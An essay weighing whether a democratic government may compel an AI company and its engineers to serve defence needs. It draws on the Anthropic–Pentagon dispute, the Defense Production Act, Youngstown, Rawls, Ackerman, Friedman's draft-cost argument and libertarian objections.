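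Amodei's reason for the limit on weapons was largely technical. In a television interview replayed in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, he said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved and are nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also worried about oversight, because there would be no human soldiers choosing the targets. Although he didn't say so, their absence presumably matters partly because soldiers can refuse an unlawful order to shoot, and an army of drones may have no human in a position to do so.

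Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give little protection, because the law might permit something no legislature had considered. He says the country must defend itself against autocracies such as China and Russia, but in ways that preserve its democratic values.

The democratic argument has some force against the limit on weapons but seems weaker against the limit on surveillance. A maker's warning that its product is unreliable is good evidence, but armies often use risky equipment, and a commander might reasonably decide that the risk is worth taking. It is less obvious that officials should have the final say over surveillance of their own voters, because surveillance of dissenters can damage the elections that give officials their authority.

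The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and civil liberties groups. The libertarian Cato Institute joined one of the briefs. This range of support makes it hard to dismiss the company's position as hostility to the armed forces, though it doesn't settle the argument.

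### How the army acts and what a citizen must supply

The democratic argument is most persuasive about military decisions. An elected government should decide whether to go to war and which targets to attack, and a software company should not be able to overrule it. But this does not mean that the government may take whatever it needs to carry out those decisions. A general who decides to capture a town still needs a requisition law to take a farmer's lorry, and that law must be justified separately.

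Luckey tends to conflate a government's power to forbid sales with its power to compel them. He says he will follow the government on whom he "can and cannot sell to". But a ban on selling missiles to a hostile state only restricts trade, and few people object to it. Ordering a company to sell to its own government requires a further power, so someone can accept every export control and still think that a company may turn down a customer.

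His example is Google, which withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Luckey thinks such refusals would give executives more power over foreign policy than the president. The aftermath suggests otherwise, because Google decided only what it would build itself, not whether the United States would use AI to study drone footage. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Heather Roff, who wrote its AI ethics principles, told WBUR that it now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Claude as one component.

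A refusal has more effect when there is no substitute. In February Claude was the only model in the Pentagon's classified systems, and an official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". A company in that position can affect what the army does, at least until a replacement is ready. Unlike Google's withdrawal, Anthropic's limits would also have continued to apply inside the Pentagon after the sale. But the government had agreed to those terms, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If that was true, nobody had a lasting veto. Otherwise, the case for compulsion would depend on the army's need for Claude, and officials would have to show how serious it was.

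### Serving a cause that the voters got wrong

Suppose a government has the authority to demand a company's help, but the company believes the cause is unjust. The American philosopher David Estlund considered the soldier's version of this problem in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007). He compared the soldier to a jailer who believes the jury made a mistake but must still carry out the sentence rather than substitute his own verdict for the court's. Estlund argued that a soldier can likewise be morally bound to fight in a war that is in fact unjust, provided that the political process behind the order was properly considering whether the war was just. The mistake must be honest and not too severe.

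The philosopher Massimo Renzo rejected this conclusion in *Democratic Authority and the Duty to Fight Unjust Wars* (2013). The comparison with the jailer seems to break down in war. A convicted man lives under the legal system that tried him and had a chance to present his defence, but the people whom a foreign army bombs had no vote in the election and no hearing before the decision. It is hard to see how a vote among Americans could remove a foreign civilian's right not to be killed, or give anyone a duty to violate it.

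Surveillance of Americans is different, because the people affected belong to the democracy that authorises it. Estlund's argument would have more force here, as long as the surveillance did not interfere with the democratic process that gave it authority. A programme that tracked opposition organisers would interfere with that process even if a majority had voted for it.

Estlund's theory helps to explain why people should obey an authority even when they can see its mistakes. A soldier is already under orders, and in an all-volunteer force he agreed to be. Applying the theory to a supplier requires a further argument that an engineer or a company is under military authority. A supplier is also usually further from the killing than a soldier, which weakens its moral objection to the work but does not oblige it to do the work.

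Estlund's condition is hard even for governments to meet. He asks for a process that examines the moral question, but an instruction to insert "any lawful use" into every contract leaves that question to existing law. A public debate in Congress on autonomous weapons would come much closer to meeting his condition.

### The president and Congress

"Elected government" can mean the president or the legislature, and the Pentagon's supporters usually mean the president. Trump wrote on 27 February that how the military fights is a decision for "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". The US Constitution gives him command, but it gives Congress the power to raise armies, fund them and make rules for them. Legislatures have traditionally decided what private citizens must contribute to national defence, as they have with taxes and the draft.

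Rozenshtein argues that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should set the rules for military AI. He thinks that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military and Hegseth would have had no reason to make his threat. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but his proposal would bind the company too. If Congress openly debated autonomous weapons and approved them, Anthropic could no longer complain that Congress had not considered them, though it could still say that Claude was not reliable enough.

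Defenders of the Pentagon can answer that Congress has already acted. It passed both the DPA and the 2018 procurement law, and the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within the procurement law. They can also argue that somebody has to decide while Congress remains silent, and that an elected president has a better claim to do so than a company does. This is a good argument about how to run a military operation, but a weaker defence of compulsion. Congress wrote the DPA in 1950 with factories in mind, and the law's breadth does not mean Congress decided that the president may order a company to retrain an AI model.

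Broad laws also tempt officials to use them for other purposes. In November 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*, Hegseth and his deputy discussed using the DPA to pressure the chip designer Nvidia into reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A Pentagon official denied that the conversation took place. The Act does not expressly authorise officials to influence who runs a private company. If the report is accurate, Luckey's worry about unaccountable power would also apply to officials appointed by elected leaders.

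### Refusing to sell and being barred from refusing

Many people who think governments should control military decisions do not think governments may force companies to sell. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised Lin's ruling on the Pentagon's behalf. Yet he grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). He objects to a vendor that takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses. On that view, the Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms, but its threat to use the DPA is much harder to defend, because using it would have taken away the company's freedom to decline.

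When Lin first blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Ending the contract would have restored full control over operations without compelling anyone. The government went further and told other companies not to use Claude in their defence work, and at first not to deal with Anthropic at all.

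A ban on dealing with third parties is closer to compulsion than the loss of a contract is, especially if officials impose it to change a company's mind. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. That finding helped the government on free speech, but it helps less on compulsion, because it means that the company's refusal led directly to its exclusion. The majority replied that Hegseth needed a "clean break", since reviewing every use of Claude separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. That explains why he removed Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot justify the wider ban on unrelated business.

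Anthropic could afford to refuse. The D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and by November it had sold shares to the public at a far higher valuation. But for a small software firm that earns most of its income from defence contractors, the threat of a designation could be enough to secure its agreement. The National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could reach ordinary commercial features, such as the ability to update a program or cut off a customer who does not pay.

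## The view that compulsion is permissible only within strict limits

Many people accept that citizens can owe a great deal to a democracy in danger, but deny that an elected government may enforce that obligation on any terms it likes. On this view, a government may compel service only if the purpose is to protect its people's freedom, nothing milder would work, and the rules keep the power small and temporary.

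The philosophical basis for this view is Rawls's theory, in which certain basic liberties come before every other social goal. Pomona College's *Rawls on liberty* (2006) gives his rule as "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". A law that reduces everyone's liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberty they share, and a law that leaves some people with less liberty than others must be acceptable to those who have less. An order that falls on a few hundred engineers would have to pass the second, harder test.

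### Rawls on conscription

Rawls applied the rule to the draft in section 58 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he discusses when a citizen may refuse to fight. He calls conscription a "drastic interference" with the basic liberties of equal citizens and thinks only a need at least as compelling as national security can justify it. In a just or nearly just society, national security means the preservation of just institutions. A legislature may therefore draft people only when, and only as far as, the defence of liberty demands it. This includes the liberty of people in other countries, so a draft to help a threatened ally could be permissible.

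Other aims cannot justify a draft because Rawls does not let a society trade basic liberties for social or economic gains, however large. He explicitly rules out economic advantage and national power as justifications. Governments that want to lead in AI usually have several motives. They may fear conquest, but they also hope to grow richer and gain influence abroad. On Rawls's view, only the fear of conquest could justify a draft.

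The philosopher Brian Barry called this strict ranking of liberty above everything else "outlandishly extreme". If an engineered virus would kill one person in ten but leave the courts, elections and newspapers intact, the rule, read literally, would not let the government draft doctors. Rawls could answer that the dead have no liberty, but then almost any threat to life becomes a threat to liberty, and the rule excludes much less than it appeared to. It seems better to accept grave threats to life as a separate justification for drafting people and keep the ban on drafting them for wealth or power.

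Even a justified draft must be fair. Rawls accepts that luck partly decides what each soldier faces, and that just institutions cannot remove the hardships of an outside attack. But he holds that these institutions should still try to ensure that all members of society share the risks more or less evenly over their lives, with no avoidable class bias in who has to serve. He also suggests that if a conscript army is less likely than a volunteer army to be used for unjustified foreign adventures, that alone may justify it.

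### From soldiers to firms and engineers

Firms have much weaker protection in this theory than soldiers do. Rawls does not count ownership of the means of production, or freedom of contract as laissez-faire economists understand it, among the basic liberties. A government may therefore make a manufacturer fill a defence order before its other orders for an ordinary good reason, such as a shortage of ventilators, without showing that liberty is in danger. The owners keep their personal liberties, including freedom of conscience and freedom from arbitrary seizure, but losing some profit does not put a shareholder in the position of a conscript. Libertarians will reject this argument because they think property and contract matter as much as the other liberties.

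Engineers are closer to soldiers than companies are. Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include free choice of occupation, though he did not offer the list as complete. It does include freedom of the person and liberty of conscience. An order to spend a year in a government laboratory or go to prison plainly restricts the first and may restrict the second. The engineer is in far less danger than a soldier, so her order may need a somewhat weaker justification. But she loses the same control as a soldier over where she lives, what she does all day and what purpose her work serves.

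The requirement of fairness is harder to apply to AI specialists. A draft lottery can spread the risk of war across millions of young people, but perhaps only a few hundred people in a country know how to build the most advanced AI models, so no lottery could spread their burden widely. The argument about foreign adventures hardly applies either, because drafting a few hundred specialists would not give most voters a personal stake in whether their country goes to war.

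### Authorisation by the legislature

The limit with the clearest legal source is that a legislature must grant the power to compel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize and run most of the country's steel mills because he believed that a national steel strike would endanger defence. He relied on no specific statute, and the US Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. According to Louis Fisher's entry on the case, only Hugo Black, who wrote the Court's opinion, and William O. Douglas insisted that a president needs specific authority to seize private property. The three dissenters thought the emergency justified the seizure.

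The most influential opinion came from Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted a president's acts by their relation to the will of Congress. A president has most authority when Congress has authorised what he does. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events. His power is "at its lowest ebb" when he goes against what Congress has said or implied. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other methods, which Truman did not use. The government could have placed compulsory orders and seized any plant that disobeyed them, or taken the mills by condemnation, which requires payment.

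The government argued that since the president had sent troops to Korea, he could seize the steel to supply them. This alarmed Jackson because it would let a president gain power at home by starting military ventures abroad. The Constitution, he wrote, did not make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". He also suspected that the framers feared emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend rights without parliament's agreement, and governments used the provision more than 250 times in thirteen years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. Britain fought both world wars under sweeping emergency laws, but Parliament could dismiss the ministers who used them. Jackson concluded that such powers are compatible with free government only when somebody other than the executive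 controls them.

An order can be wrong even if a statute authorises it, and Jackson accepted that it may be unconstitutional. The DPA is also broad enough that many orders Congress never considered fall into the category where he thought presidential power was strongest.

### Renewal and an end date

Regular votes can keep an old authorisation from becoming permanent. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator". The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or for at most two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. After six to eight months, a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency. Ackerman expected this to make emergencies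 milder as well as shorter, because a president who will need the opposition's votes for the next extension has a reason to restrain his officials.

Ackerman designed the scheme as a response to terrorist attacks, which he thought could kill huge numbers of people without bringing down the government. He conceded that when a state is fighting for its existence, any restriction might take away the tool it needs. Anyone who wants to use his scheme against an existential threat therefore needs a further argument. The best one comes from his point that wars between states end in a surrender or a treaty, while a campaign against terrorism has no clear end. A contest over AI would also have no clear end, since legislators would have no armistice to mark when it was over.

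The 80 per cent rule could still do real harm. New defences often take years to build, and a fifth of the legislators might end a programme that the country needed or demand unrelated favours for their votes. It seems sensible to reserve the rising majorities for direction of labour and to renew priority orders by ordinary vote. Ackerman makes a similar point about detention, which does far more damage to a life over six months than over a week. The harm to a company that must fill the army's orders first does not grow in the same way.

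Renewal controls how long the programme lasts, but an engineer also needs to know when her own service will end. Rome's emergency dictators served for at most six months and could not be reappointed. Ackerman reports that the republic named about ninety of them over three hundred years and that none broke the rule. A labour law could likewise release each person after a fixed term, even if the legislature voted to continue the programme with other people.

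### Necessity

The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which interpret the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, state the necessity limit most fully. A state that limits a right must use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires, and it bears the burden of justifying the limit. It may invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. In a declared emergency it must assess each measure individually, and it may not suspend a right if ordinary measures would be adequate. Economic difficulties alone do not justify suspension, and the government's own opinion of what the emergency requires is not conclusive.

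These principles are not a treaty, and the Covenant they interpret protects people rather than companies and exempts emergency service from its ban on forced labour. They are more useful here as a moral standard than as a legal barrier, because they require a government to try better pay, volunteers and other suppliers before it issues an order, and to explain why these would not be enough.

One of the principles fits new technology badly. A state may act only against an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", not merely because it fears a potential one. That is reasonable for riots and invasions, but if a defence takes three years to build, the government has to start before the attack is imminent. A danger could be treated as imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, but officials can nearly always claim that the last chance is now. A better rule might be that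 the more distant or uncertain the danger, the milder the order has to be. A forecast could then justify making a company report on its research, but not ordering its staff to work in a laboratory.

### Payment, fair shares and conscience

In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a shipbuilder had contracted to build eleven personnel boats for the US Navy. Its suppliers held liens, or legal claims securing unpaid bills, on the materials they had delivered. The government took over the unfinished boats and materials, so the suppliers could no longer enforce their liens. The Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them. Justice Black wrote that the constitutional guarantee of just compensation stops the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that, in fairness, the whole public should bear.

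*Taking "Justice and Fairness" Seriously* argues that this is a principle of distributive justice, not a theory of owners' rights. If so, it suits the moderate position because it lets the government take what it needs but spreads the cost across the public. American law has not always gone so far. Justice Douglas argued in 1952 that the public purse should bear the loss whenever the government takes property for a war effort, but he was writing in dissent. The US Supreme Court quoted the passage in *National Board of Young Men's Christian Assns. v. United States*.

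The guarantee of compensation also covers only property. A shareholder can claim compensation for a requisitioned factory, but an engineer conscripted for a year would have to rely on whatever the legislature had promised her. A consistent defender of limits would want her to be paid what she would have earned, including any company shares she lost by leaving, and her old job to be kept open.

Some people will object to the work however much they are paid. Rawls thinks that a citizen may refuse to serve in a particular war if its aims are clearly unjust or if the army regularly violates the moral law of war. He thinks a general willingness to resist the claims of states is all the more necessary because their aims are so often predatory. The United Nations principles list freedom of conscience among the rights that no emergency can suspend. A law that directs engineers therefore needs an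 exemption for conscientious refusal, though the government may ask objectors to do other useful work.

### Three orders to an AI company

Suppose that a rival state is about two years from having an AI system that could shut down the United States' power grid and military communications, and that it plans to use the threat to dictate terms. The rival's use of the technology would endanger the nation as a self-governing society. Relying on the Defense Production Act as it stood in the autumn of 2026, the president gives three orders to the company with the best comparable model. It must serve the armed forces before other customers, drop its restrictions on military use of the model, and send twenty named researchers to a government laboratory.

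| Limit | Priority access | Removal of use restrictions | Assignment of named researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The DPA grants it | Lawyers disagree | Fails without a new statute |
| Renewal | Weak: Congress votes on the Act, not the order | Weak, for the same reason | Fails: no vote on directing labour |
| Necessity | Passes if capacity is short | Fails if another supplier will do | Fails until volunteers have had a chance |
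| Compensation and fair shares | Passes at a normal price | Payment is easy but may miss the point | Payment is possible, but a few people carry the burden |
| Conscience | Usually passes | Depends on whether staff must retrain the model | Fails without an exemption |
| End date | Easy to add | Hard to undo after retraining | Passes only with a fixed term |

Priority access comes closest to passing. The company already sells the model, and serving one customer first requires no new work that its staff might find abhorrent. The order would fail the necessity test if the company had spare capacity, because the government could buy what it wanted. It would also fail if the customers who lost their place included hospitals that relied on the model for urgent care, because paying the company would not help those hospitals.

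An order to drop a company's restrictions should be judged separately for each restriction if, like Anthropic's, they cover both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Removing the limit on surveillance would do little to stop a foreign attack on the grid, and it would reduce the liberty that the order is supposed to protect. Officials who fear that enemy agents are at work inside the country can investigate them under ordinary warrants. The limit on weapons is a closer case, and an order to remove it might pass if no other model could run an essential defence and waiting for human approval would make that defence useless. By this test, the Pentagon's reliance on Claude in February 2026 could at most have justified a short order, lasting until one of Hegseth's other vendors was ready.

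Sending named researchers to a laboratory fails most of the tests. A court could take the DPA's exclusion of employment contracts as a sign that Congress did not want the president to direct labour under the Act. The president's power would then be at what Jackson called its "lowest ebb". Naming individuals is also a problem because the United Nations principles require a "law of general application", and an official who can pick individuals can pick the company's loudest critics. A better law would define the skill the country needed and require impartial selection among everyone who had it.

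Even this order could be justifiable if only thirty people understood the kind of system the rival is building, and only five of them had volunteered despite an offer of excellent pay. Congress might then pass a law directing the others to defensive work for nine months, with full pay and an exemption for conscientious objectors. The burden would still fall on very few people. But Rawls's rule requires that they could reasonably accept having less liberty than their neighbours, and they might accept it for nine months if the alternative was foreign domination.

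### Whether the limits are too slow or too weak

A government facing destruction may not have time for votes, hearings and a search for volunteers. Directing labour would seldom help in an emergency that lasts hours, because engineers could not build a new system in a day. Priority orders might help, and the legislature can authorise those in advance. Legislative and recruitment delays matter more in emergencies that last weeks or months. The DPA is close to lapsing, so it is reasonable to fear that a divided legislature will let a necessary power expire.

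The philosopher Tom Sorell, in *Emergencies and Politics* (2013), argues that emergencies can justify actions that would normally be wrong. He draws on Hobbes, who gave rulers wide freedom to choose how to provide security and, as Sorell notes in *Emergencies in Sober Hobbesianism*, demanded absolute submission to the law. Sorell's "sober" version takes threats to life and limb as seriously as Hobbes did but keeps politics liberal and democratic. On this approach, a government could act before completing every safeguard if waiting would lead to many deaths. That reasoning would not justify skipping safeguards that cause no delay, such as paying people or writing an end date into the order.

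The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet go further, proposing that officials openly break the law in a crisis and let the public decide afterwards whether to forgive them. This keeps the emergency from distorting the law. But Ackerman replies that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up panic so that they can continue it. An engineer who had already been forced to spend a year in the laboratory would also gain little if the public later decided that the order was wrong.

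The opposite objection is that the limits will fail exactly when people need them. Justice Black's career illustrates this. He wrote the opinions that stopped Truman's seizure and protected the boatbuilder's suppliers, but he also wrote the 1944 decision in *Korematsu v. United States* that upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Ackerman calls him a great civil libertarian and takes the case as evidence of how dangerous the emergency looked at the time. Congress did not compensate the internees until 1988.

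In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that liberal values keep their force during an emergency, even when other values, such as public safety, temporarily outweigh them. She rejects the idea that an emergency replaces the normal rules with different ones. An official who overrides a right must therefore still answer for it, and cannot treat the emergency as a complete defence. Lazar describes officials' obligations well, but her account does not ensure that courts will enforce them when judges are frightened.

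Automatic expiry is more promising because it does not depend on a brave judge. When a power lapses on a fixed date, the government has to find the votes to continue it, so opponents do not need a majority to repeal it. A frightened legislature may renew the power repeatedly or repeal the expiry date. But someone who expects officials to break every limit has a reason to refuse them the power to compel engineers at all, rather than grant it without limits.

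## The case against compulsion

Some people would not give the state this power at all, for three reasons that are easy to confuse. Those who argue from rights say that a person's work belongs to her and that no emergency entitles the state to it. Those who argue from cost say that compulsion only looks cheap, because the people forced to serve bear an expense that never appears in the budget. Those who argue from power say that a government able to commandeer the most powerful technology endangers the democracy it means to defend.

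The economist Walter Oi held two of these views. According to the economics website Econlib, he opposed the American draft because he thought people should decide for themselves whether to join the army, but his contribution to the debate was an estimate of what the draft cost. A government that paid drafted engineers everything they lost would address the cost but not his reason for objecting.

### Whether an emergency gives the state a title to work

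Nozick made the best-known argument from rights. He claimed that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor", which *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* calls his most famous objection to taxes. He began from the premise that the state may not seize a man's leisure by making him work extra hours for the needy. In a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reproduces, he then asked how the state could be entitled to take goods from a man who chose to work those hours. Nozick saw no reason to protect a man who prefers free evenings but not one who prefers the things he can buy by working.

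Nozick was attacking taxes for welfare, and he took it for granted that forced labour was wrong. His view of defence is more awkward for opponents of compulsion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he accepted a minimal state, which protects only life, liberty, property and contract, and whatever taxes it needs. Such a state would presumably also protect people from invasion. If it may tax them to pay for an army, and taxing them is on a par with forcing them to work, it is hard to see why it may not force them to work for the army.

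Opponents of compulsion can stay consistent by rejecting taxes for defence as well. An essay from the 1960s on the website of the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, says that people who feel threatened should defend themselves or "hire willing men", and calls any other arrangement enslavement and robbery. But this position has no good answer to free riding, in which people enjoy a shared defence and leave others to pay for it.

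The other response is to deny that taxes and forced labour are equally bad. Cato Unbound's *There Is No Libertarian Case for National Military Service* (2013) argues that a tax in work is always worse than a tax in money, because people can earn the money in any lawful way they like. An engineer who hates weapons can write accounting software and pay her share of the defence budget from what she earns. This seems the better answer, though it means giving up Nozick's comparison. Taxes also address free riding by making everyone contribute, so the state does not need to direct anyone's labour for that purpose.

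### What Hayek conceded

The economist Friedrich Hayek, whom many opponents of state power admire, accepted compulsory military service, although he wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that a citizen and his property are not "a means to be used" for the government's purposes. He thought that conscription and taxes, though unavoidable, lose most of the evil of coercion because they are predictable and enforced "irrespective of how the individual would otherwise employ his energies". People can therefore plan their lives around a known period of service. He still called conscription severe coercion while it lasts, and said that nobody could call a lifelong conscript free. For duties that arrive without warning, such as jury service, he wanted a lottery, not an official, to choose people.

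His concession does not cover an order sending named AI researchers to a government laboratory. They could not have planned for it, and the government would choose them because of how they employ their energies. A standing law that made a year of service a known condition of advanced work on AI would come closer to meeting his terms, at least for people who entered the field after the law passed.

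Stricter libertarians reject even the limited concession. Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a chapter from a book by the economist Murray Rothbard, finds a "fundamental and grievous flaw" in how Hayek defines coercion. Rothbard defines it as invasive physical violence or the threat of it, so threatening someone with prison is coercive even with ten years' notice.

### Locke's sergeant

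The English philosopher John Locke is often cited for the view that governments exist to protect property. In section 139 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he observed that a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can hang him for deserting, but neither may take any of his property. First Things' *Limited government* remarks that the illustration "is not reassuring", and Locke does seem to have cared more about property than about lives.

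Locke reasoned that a commander's power exists to preserve the army and the country, and extends only as far as that purpose requires. Obedience under fire serves that purpose, but taking the soldier's savings has "nothing to do with it". In the next section he allows taxes to support the government if the majority consents, directly or through its representatives. His rule therefore protects property mainly from commanders and kings, and much less from an elected legislature.

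Locke's argument that a commander may not take a soldier's penny would be little help to an AI company. The penny is no use in battle, but an AI model might be exactly what the army needs, and if the legislature had agreed, Locke's reasoning would let the government take it. His argument would work better against an official who used the emergency to get something unrelated, such as influence over who runs the company.

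American law treats property and service differently, since the guarantee of compensation applied in *Armstrong* covers only property. In *Lichter*, the Supreme Court reasoned from the government's power to draft people to a power over company profits. An opponent of compulsion can argue in the other direction, that a country that has to pay for a boat should certainly have to pay for two years of somebody's life. Consistency alone cannot settle which argument is right. But if either property or time deserves more protection, it should be time, because a person can't recover lost years the way a company can earn back lost money.

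### The cost that the budget leaves out

In the 1960s many American officials believed that the country could not afford a volunteer army. The economist Milton Friedman replied, in *Why Not a Volunteer Army?* (1967, reprinted 1981), that they were confusing the apparent cost with the real one. By their reasoning, he wrote, the Great Pyramid was cheap because slaves built it. The real cost of a conscript is the amount for which he would serve willingly. If the army pays him less, he bears the difference as a tax in the form of labor.

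New recruits then received about $45 a week, including the value of food and housing, while most young men could earn at least twice that in civilian jobs. Friedman relied on Oi, who estimated that $80 to $100 a week would attract enough volunteers. Econlib's *Walter Oi, RIP* (2013) reports that Oi estimated a hidden loss of between $826 million and $1.134 billion, in the dollars of the time, to draftees and to men who enlisted only because they expected to be drafted.

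President Richard Nixon took up the idea, calling the underpayment a "huge hidden tax", according to the U.S. Army's *The All-Volunteer Army at 50*. Friedman served on the commission that studied the change (Singleton, *Slaves or Mercenaries*, 2014). The President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970), usually called the Gates Commission, estimated the hidden tax at $2 billion a year, or about $3,600 for each man who paid it. Three-quarters of this was lost earnings, and the rest was the extra pay that would have made the men willing to serve. On average the tax took 48 per cent of what they would have earned as civilians, and only about 8 per cent of the men who turned nineteen each year would have to pay it.

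Young men also stayed in college, took exempt jobs, married early or left the country to avoid the draft. The Gates Commission thought this avoidance might cost one and a half times as much as the tax itself, in which case each dollar the government gained cost the public $2.50. That figure rests on indirect evidence and is much less certain than the estimate of lost pay.

The Gates Commission did not object to a tax in itself. When people argued that the young had a duty to serve, it answered that the real question was whether everyone shared that duty. It quoted Benjamin Franklin, who had complained two centuries earlier that the British navy forced sailors to serve for 25 shillings a month when merchant ships paid 75. Franklin asked whether the richer part of a community could justly compel the poorer to fight for them at whatever wage the rich thought fit.

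### Five thousand engineers and 150 million taxpayers

The same calculation works for engineers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government directs 5,000 AI engineers to defence laboratories for two years, and that each earns $350,000 a year less than before. Each engineer loses $700,000, and together they lose $3.5 billion. The defence budget includes their government salaries but not this loss. If 150 million taxpayers shared the loss equally, each would pay about $23 over the two years.

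The Gates Commission would also have counted the extra pay needed to get the engineers to volunteer. If that were another $150,000 a year per engineer, the total would rise to $5 billion, or about $33 per taxpayer.

It is hard to see why 5,000 people should carry a burden that would hardly be noticeable if everyone shared it. These engineers are rich, unlike Franklin's sailors, so the complaint that a draft falls on people with low incomes does not apply. But their wealth is a reason to tax all high incomes, including those of bankers and surgeons, and the order takes money only from people with one particular skill. If nobody else can do the work, that may explain why these engineers have to do it, but not why they should do it at a loss.

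Cheap labour also encourages waste. The Gates Commission estimated that replacing soldiers with civilians in 117,000 military posts would save about $100 million a year, because the services had been using soldiers who seemed to cost less than they did. If a laboratory got leading researchers for a fraction of their usual salary, its managers would have little reason to check whether they needed all 5,000. Hiding the cost also prevents voters from judging whether the programme is worth it. The Commission accepted that taxpayers who saw the full cost might choose a smaller army, and thought they were entitled to do so.

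The argument from cost more clearly supports paying the engineers properly than leaving them alone. But some of them would refuse at any price, and no payment from taxpayers would make up their loss. The case against compelling them rests on their rights rather than on cost.

### When money may not be enough

Friedman made an exception for a major war that needs most of the country's young men. The taxes required to pay volunteers could then do more harm than the hidden tax of a draft, he wrote, and "a strong case can be made for compulsory service". The Gates Commission recommended a standby draft that Congress could activate at the president's request. But Friedman's exception depends mainly on how many people are needed. Paying a few thousand engineers would not strain a large country's budget, so on his reasoning an emergency that calls for rare skills supports compulsion much less than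 one that calls for millions of soldiers.

In an Econlib discussion of the draft, Richard Hunter said that in a "struggle for the survival of our society" you throw up your hands and "tax everybody 100 percent". Such a tax would at least spread the burden across everybody.

Defenders of compulsion have a stronger case when an essential supplier demands a ruinous price. Hayek imagined people who settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, then find that only one spring is left. Its owner can make them do almost anything, which Hayek called true coercion. His remedy was to make the owner treat all customers alike, which is much milder than taking the spring. Under that rule, a company with the only adequate AI model would have to sell to the army on the terms it gave everyone else. This would prevent extortion, but it would not remove limits that every customer accepts.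 Anthropic would have passed this test in early 2026, since its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones.

Arbitration works less well for individuals. An arbitrator could set a fair wage for an engineer who was holding out for more money, but the ruling would be no use unless the law made her accept it. A genuine hold-out therefore seems to justify some compulsion, as long as officials can distinguish it from a conscientious refusal. An engineer who is bargaining will accept a high enough offer, but one with a moral objection probably will not.

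Money may also work too slowly. Neither a salary nor an order can turn a student into an expert on advanced AI in six months. Both can only move existing experts between employers, but an order does so sooner and includes people who would have refused an offer. Friedman and the Gates Commission answered that a draft was slow too, because new soldiers needed months of training. That answer is weaker here because engineers already have their skills. The argument for compulsion is strongest when a rival's use of the technology threatens the nation within months, few people can help, and a generous offer has failed. Even then, the government might get poor work, because it is hard to tell whether a reluctant researcher is really trying.

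### Companies as a check on the state

The argument from power would still apply if the government paid everyone in full. A state that depends on willing suppliers has to persuade them, and they can refuse to support a bad cause. Friedman described voluntary recruitment as a "continuing referendum of the public at large", because an unpopular war would make it harder to find soldiers. He also noted that young men believed the authorities were using the draft to discourage protest. A government that could assign engineers to particular laboratories could use that power to discourage its critics in the industry.

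The Daily Economy's *Anthropic vs. The Pentagon* applies this argument to AI. It accepts that the government must be able to obtain what it needs for defence, but points out that officials spent years telling AI companies to build ethical limits into their products, and then punished one for applying such limits to the government. It describes the dispute as one about a product's "moral design", unlike older disputes about steel or aircraft.

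Competition between companies weakens the argument. The Daily Economy concedes that when one firm refuses, others may step forward for the money, and that firms competing for favour give the state more leverage. The state may need only one willing supplier to get round the check. A refusal is much weaker than a veto, but it is still useful because it can cause delay and publicity. Anthropic's refusal brought the Pentagon's terms before the public and the courts.

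Hayek worried less about the laws a democracy passes than about the powers it gives officials. He argued that elected assemblies cannot effectively control agencies that have wide coercive powers for particular purposes. His claim is too strong, since Congress took back some of the powers it had granted under the Defense Production Act in 1953. But an assembly would find it harder to take back control of a technology that the executive could use to watch its members and their voters.

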